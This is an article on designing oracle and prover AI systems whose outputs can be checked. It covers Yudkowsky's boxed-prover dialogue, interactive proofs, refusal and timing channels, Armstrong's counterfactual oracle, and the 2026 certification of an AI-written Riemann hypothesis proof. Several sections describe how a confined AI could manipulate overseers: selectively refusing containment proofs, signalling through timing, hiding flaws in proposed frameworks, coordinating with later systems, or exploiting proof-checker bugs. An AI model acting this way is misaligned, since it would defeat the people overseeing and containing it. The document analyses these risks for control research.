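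Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. A record of failed attacks would help people decide which cryptographic systems to trust. It could also show attackers which approaches to skip, though that seems a small drawback for systems that many people already study openly.

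Review also takes time. According to Coin Insider, Claude developed the July attack on AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If AI systems find results faster than people can assess them, institutions will have to delay publication or use AI reviewers. An AI reviewer would need a model of people to judge who might be harmed, though not to check whether an attack works. Developers could at least keep the reviewer that judges harm separate from the system searching for attacks, so that the searching system wouldn't need a model of people or decide what people get to know.

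## Letting out only what a checker can vouch for

Developers can go further than separating the system that finds results from the one that reviews them. They can release only the checker's verdict and hide everything else the AI system wrote, including the proof. This leaves the system almost no way to influence anyone, but it often withholds what people wanted.

AI safety researchers have designed oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, that can output more than a verdict but can't choose what they output. These designs work best when a problem has a single short answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows both the use and the limits of a verdict alone. In November 2026, people established within a day that the proof was correct, although nobody understood it. Mathematicians then began working out the ideas in the proof, which they couldn't learn from a verdict.

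### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's argument that a safe prover would be useless comes from an imagined dialogue in which Alice thinks an oracle is much safer than an AI that acts in the world, and Bob doubts it.

Alice first proposes putting the AI on a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the AI could manipulate the person who reads them. Alice suggests not telling it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits, and he points out that the AI can still choose when to send them. She then proposes asking it which of two policies is better. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals would pick the policy that suits it.

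Alice's final version works like this:

1. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics.
2. The AI looks for a proof and sends it to a verifier.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. Thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the verifier.

This bit is safer than the one about policies because the AI can get a 1 only if the theorem has a proof. Its only choice is whether to supply a proof. Bob agrees that the system might work, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

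Bob counts an achievement as useful only if it is large enough to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems, and for him two centuries' worth of mathematical progress would not be enough. He estimates that his own field, the theory of safe AI, would be only a week or a month ahead if it had always had Alice's box, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove.

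Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too. Bob finds this much more dangerous. An AI that proposes a framework for building other AI systems, and proves something about it, could hide a flaw in the framework itself. The proof would still be valid, and the checker would return 1. The AI could also choose from many frameworks, and use that choice to influence how people build later systems.

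Bob's second objection is more convincing than his first. "Useless" is too strong a word for anyone with a more ordinary goal. For example, an engineer who has already written a program and wants to know whether it can ever crash needs only the verdict.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

A 2022 proposal tried to let more out of the box. It starts from problems where a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, lets a program quickly confirm a yes answer. For the question "Does N have a factor between 1 and 1,000?", the certificate is the factor. For "Does this theorem have a proof shorter than a million lines?", it is the proof. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

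A no is usually harder to confirm than a yes. A prover can show that N has a factor below 1,000 by giving that factor, but there is no single number it can give to show that N has none. For many such problems, nobody knows of a short certificate for a no. The 2022 proposal therefore uses interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover and makes random choices that the prover can't see.

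In a standard example, the prover tries to show that two networks of dots joined by lines differ in more than how their dots are labelled.

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles its labels.
2. It shows the shuffled network to the prover and asks which of the two it came from.
3. They repeat this 30 times.

If the networks are different, a capable enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 30 times in a row is about one in a billion. After 30 correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the networks are different, even though it couldn't have worked that out alone.

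Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier can use such conversations to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer might take. These problems include perfect play in many board games on boards of any size. The AI would still have to find the answers, though. The 2022 proposal leaves open how much extra work the AI would have to do as the prover, and that work could make the scheme impractical.

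### Specifications with one answer

A company that wants a chip design needs more than confirmation that one exists. But if the AI can choose among accepted designs, it can again use that choice to send messages. The 2022 proposal solves this by making the specification stricter. People ask for the shortest accepted output, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short, so only one output can pass.

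Sometimes the accepted outputs can be narrowed to one without any drawback. For RSA-896, adding the condition p < q would leave only one of the two accepted outputs. If a theorem asks for an integer whose square is 4, a rule that picks the shortest answer would select "2" over "−2".

People can also extract the answer through yes-or-no questions. Suppose the accepted outputs, written in bits, are 0110, 0111, 1100 and some longer ones.

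| Question about accepted outputs | Answer | What people know so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does one have 3 bits or fewer? | No | At least 4 bits |
| Does one have exactly 4 bits? | Yes | 4 bits |
| Does one of these start with 0? | Yes | 0 _ _ _ |
| Does one start with 00? | No | 0 1 _ _ |
| Does one start with 010? | No | 0 1 1 _ |
| Is 0110 one of them? | Yes | 0110 |

The AI supports each yes answer with a certificate and each no answer with an interactive proof. The verifier checks these and then discards them. Finding a design of about 1,000 bits would take roughly ten yes-or-no questions for its length and 1,000 more for its contents.

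The design can be long, but the AI chooses none of it, because the specification determines the design just as the definition of π determines its digits. A malicious system and a helpful one would therefore have to return the same design. Limiting the AI's choice is different from limiting the length of its output, and Alice's box limits both.

The AI must also show that nothing shorter would pass, which can be far harder than finding an answer. For a 1,000-bit answer, it must rule out about 2^1000 shorter strings. A clever proof might rule them all out at once, but nobody knows a fast method that works in general. Demanding the shortest possible proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be hopeless.

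The shortest output may also be a bad one. The smallest circuit that meets a specification leaves out every protection that the specification doesn't require, including protection against attacks like Spectre. The shortest proof of a theorem may be the hardest to follow. The rule also prevents a well-meaning AI from picking a better output. Misformalisations turn up even in statements that experts have reviewed, and under this rule the AI can do nothing to soften their effects. The 2022 proposal raises a related problem with using such an oracle to design parts of other AI systems. The oracle couldn't choose a dangerous part on purpose, but the part that scores best on a test might still behave dangerously elsewhere.

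An easier method is to let the AI find any output the checker accepts, then have a simple program rewrite it in a standard form. The program could delete comments, rename variables in order and sort the inputs of each AND gate, so that none of these could carry a message. This would reduce how much information the AI could hide, but it could still hide some in its choice of overall design.

### Refusing to answer and choosing when

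Even a system with only one acceptable answer can decline to give it. Nobody can tell from outside whether a prover failed to find a proof or withheld it. If people ask 20 questions that the system could answer, it can produce any of 2^20 = 1,048,576 patterns of answers and refusals.

The system can make use of this without a secret code. Suppose developers ask for ten improvements to an AI chip and ten proofs that their containment software works. A system that supplies only the chip improvements has not lied, but the developers now have faster AI and no better way to contain it. They may decide containment is too hard and ask about something else. The 2022 proposal treats this as a potentially fatal problem.

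A system could do this on purpose only if it had a motive and a model of humans that let it predict how they would respond to its refusals. A prover rewarded separately for each proof loses reward when it refuses, although it may not have learned to value exactly what its developers rewarded.

How much a system can convey by refusing depends on what people do after a refusal.

| Procedure | Possible patterns | Most it can carry |
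|---|---|---|
| Ask all 20 questions whatever happens | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Stop at the first refusal | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Make one request for all 20 answers | 2 | 1 bit |

The same applies to extracting a design bit by bit. If people give up at the first refusal, a system asked about 1,000 questions can choose only where to stop, which conveys about 10 bits. But stricter procedures waste more work, because a single question that really is too hard means abandoning the rest.

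People could instead write all their questions in advance, so that a refusal can't affect what they ask next. But a refusal could still affect what they do with the answers, and according to the 2022 proposal, a fixed list might be a severe handicap. Another option is to give several AI systems problems of varying difficulty and look for one that solves hard problems but fails on easy ones. However, people are poor judges of difficulty. For example, Erdős problem 124 was listed as open until an AI found that one version of it followed from a known test.

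If one prover refuses to give a proof, a second prover given the same theorem can expose the refusal by finding the proof, unless it refuses too. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice assumes that an AI couldn't coordinate with later systems it has never met, and Bob insists that it could. If Bob is right, adding more provers helps much less.

Timing is easier to deal with. A system that can answer at any second within an hour has 3,600 choices, so the time it picks can convey almost 12 bits. The developers can remove this channel by releasing every result at a fixed deadline and counting anything later as a refusal. They also have to hide everything else that varies with the system's behaviour, such as error messages and memory use. In the Spectre attack, the time taken to read a few memory locations was enough to reveal a password. Someone who runs Lean in the ordinary way sees both the running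 time and the error messages, so they learn more than one bit.

### Rewarding only unread answers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed changing the reward and leaving the output alone. His "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. A random device decides whether to hide it. It might hide one answer in 100.
3. If the answer is hidden, nobody reads it. A program later compares it with what really happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
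4. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens next.

The reward is therefore H × R, where R is the accuracy of the answer and H is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it.

This matters for predictions that can make themselves true. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail this month. If the oracle predicts that it will, customers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the oracle predicts that it won't, customers stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would turn out to be correct, so an ordinary oracle could earn full reward even though its answer determined whether the bank failed. The counterfactual oracle has to predict what would happen without its forecast, so it would answer that the bank will survive.

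This design helps less with a prover, because announcing a theorem doesn't make it true. It mainly helps because a prover might otherwise earn more reward by steering mathematicians towards posing easy theorems first, and a proof that nobody reads can't steer them. Training on Lean's verdicts already comes close to Armstrong's scheme, because nobody reads most of the proofs that a prover writes during training.

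The design doesn't limit the content or length of the answers people read, which can still mislead them by accident or through habits the oracle has learned. The design also depends on the oracle having learned to optimize only for the hidden cases. Armstrong described a second oracle that avoids the first problem by choosing from a short list of answers people wrote in advance.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

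In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the formal statement the next day.

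It helped that on November 12 Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

Only the first of these needs a mathematician's judgement, and people had answered it long before. Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in March 2025, some 20 months before there was a proof. In slightly simplified notation, it looks like this:

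```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line takes any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. The second excludes the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The last line excludes 1, because Mathlib assigns the function a value there although ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Every remaining s must have real part 1/2.

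The definition is short, but it relies on Mathlib's longer definition of the zeta function. There is some reason to trust that definition too, because Loeffler and Stoll used the same body of theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with the proof.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on supervising AI with formal methods, recommends having a checker check the long argument, so that people only have to judge whether a short statement means what they intended. The essay adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

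Alpöge and Claude had no influence over the statement, which the communities took straight from Mathlib for the comparison.

The remaining danger was that the code might interfere with the check. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking a proof about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code in a Lean project can spoil the verification or delete files. The communities therefore ran their checkers on an export, a list of definitions and logical steps that a checker can read without running any of the original code. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, rebuilding the whole project on a separate machine with no network connection produced an identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

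Several independent checkers then accepted the export. One of them, con-leche, was almost new. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that a prover might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had never seen an AI do this without being told to, but built con-leche anyway. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts.

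The certification resembled Alice's box in some ways. People had fixed the theorem in advance, and the checkers' verdict didn't depend on anything Claude wrote in a comment. But Claude wasn't confined, and destroying the proof would have greatly reduced the public's confidence in it. Alice's single bit convinces only those who trust whoever built the box, whereas people who wanted to compile Alpöge's code themselves needed all of it. A zero-knowledge proof can convince outsiders that a valid proof exists without showing it to them, but it would probably take a lot of computation for a proof this long.

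### Why mathematicians wanted more

According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human yet understood it. That included Alpöge, who admitted publishing a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He now wants to understand the proof better, simplify it and explain it, according to Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*.

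Other mathematicians expect a much shorter version exists. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP there would be simpler ways to prove it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London hopes that mathematicians working together can get the proof below 10,000 pages, or perhaps even 1,000. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* includes Saha's explanation that understanding the proof, unlike just knowing that it exists, could lead to new conjectures and new areas of mathematics.

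Shortening on this scale has a recent precedent. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University reported that he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

But shortening a proof takes some understanding of it, and AI proofs leave out much of what readers usually rely on. A mathematician who has spent years on a problem knows which approaches failed and which steps matter, and this shapes how they write. Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra". A proof can pass every check in Lean without it.

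De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so one that gives nobody any insight isn't a proof. They acknowledge that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes, and rely on what other mathematicians already know. Their argument explains well why so many mathematicians were dissatisfied, but it is a poor reason to doubt that the hypothesis has been settled, since a gap-free derivation from the axioms is better evidence of truth than most published proofs.

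Meanwhile, people outside the field learned about the proof from text that no program had checked. Alpöge's announcement said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the number. Three days later, Alpöge said the number was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000. Lean had confirmed every step of the proof, but it had not checked the page count. In this case, the misleading claim came from a person and did little harm.

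AI-written explanations soon followed. On November 28, a week after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, the Yale biologist Casey Dunn put online Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 wrote this interactive guide at Dunn's request, and it includes a chapter on the proof. The hypothesis gives the line on which the unknown zeros of the zeta function lie, but not their positions on that line. The guide's introduction, however, says that the hypothesis gives the exact location of the zeros. Simplifications like this are normal in popular writing, and a human author might well have made the same one, but it could lead a reader to believe that the theorem settles more than it does.

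### Which uses need only a verdict

Some uses of the Riemann hypothesis need only the verdict. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without the "if". Alpöge's library also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, which settles an old question about testing primes. Gary Miller and Eric Bach had shown that, if this hypothesis holds, a number n must be prime once it passes a quick test for every base up to

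2 × (ln n)².

For a 1024-bit number, that is about a million bases. The test is now proven to work, and people can use it without understanding Alpöge's argument. The practical gain is small, because software usually tries a few dozen random bases and accepts a tiny chance of error.

Verdicts are also enough when people already have an object and want to know whether it has some property. A company can ask whether a circuit it has designed matches its specification, and a bank can ask whether its encryption software ever leaks a key. The useful object came from somewhere else, so they can throw the proof away. This work would also have been possible with Alice's box.

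A design is different, because people want an object they don't yet have.

| What people want | What has to leave the system | How much the system can choose | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know whether a theorem holds | One bit | Whether to answer | The theorem statement |
| To know whether an existing circuit is correct | One bit | Whether to answer | The list of required properties |
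| The factors of a number | Two primes, smaller one first | Whether to answer | Whether to publish them |
| A new circuit | The circuit file | Anything the specification leaves open | The specification, and whether to manufacture |
| The ideas behind a proof | Text or pictures | Almost everything | Whether the explanation is right and what it leaves out |

Circuits are the hardest case to classify. Machines manufacture a chip from its layout file, so in principle nobody has to read the file, and a program can convert it to a standard form before manufacture. Leaving the file unread is safe only if the specification includes everything that matters. Otherwise, an engineer has to look at the design, and someone who can't follow it will also want an explanation.

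No checker can verify a whole explanation, because how good an explanation is depends on what its reader already knows. Developers can at least have a separate system, or a person, explain the finished proof instead of the prover. A misleading explanation would then not affect the theorem, though it could still lead a mathematician to spend months on the wrong approach.

People can also work out part of an explanation from verdicts alone. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem he was not quite sure of. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through a "thick jungle". Someone working like this can delete an assumption and run the checker to see whether the proof still passes. The person chooses each question, and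 the checker returns a single bit that no prover had any part in. But a proof with 175,187 files allows an enormous number of such questions, and someone still has to guess which are worth asking.
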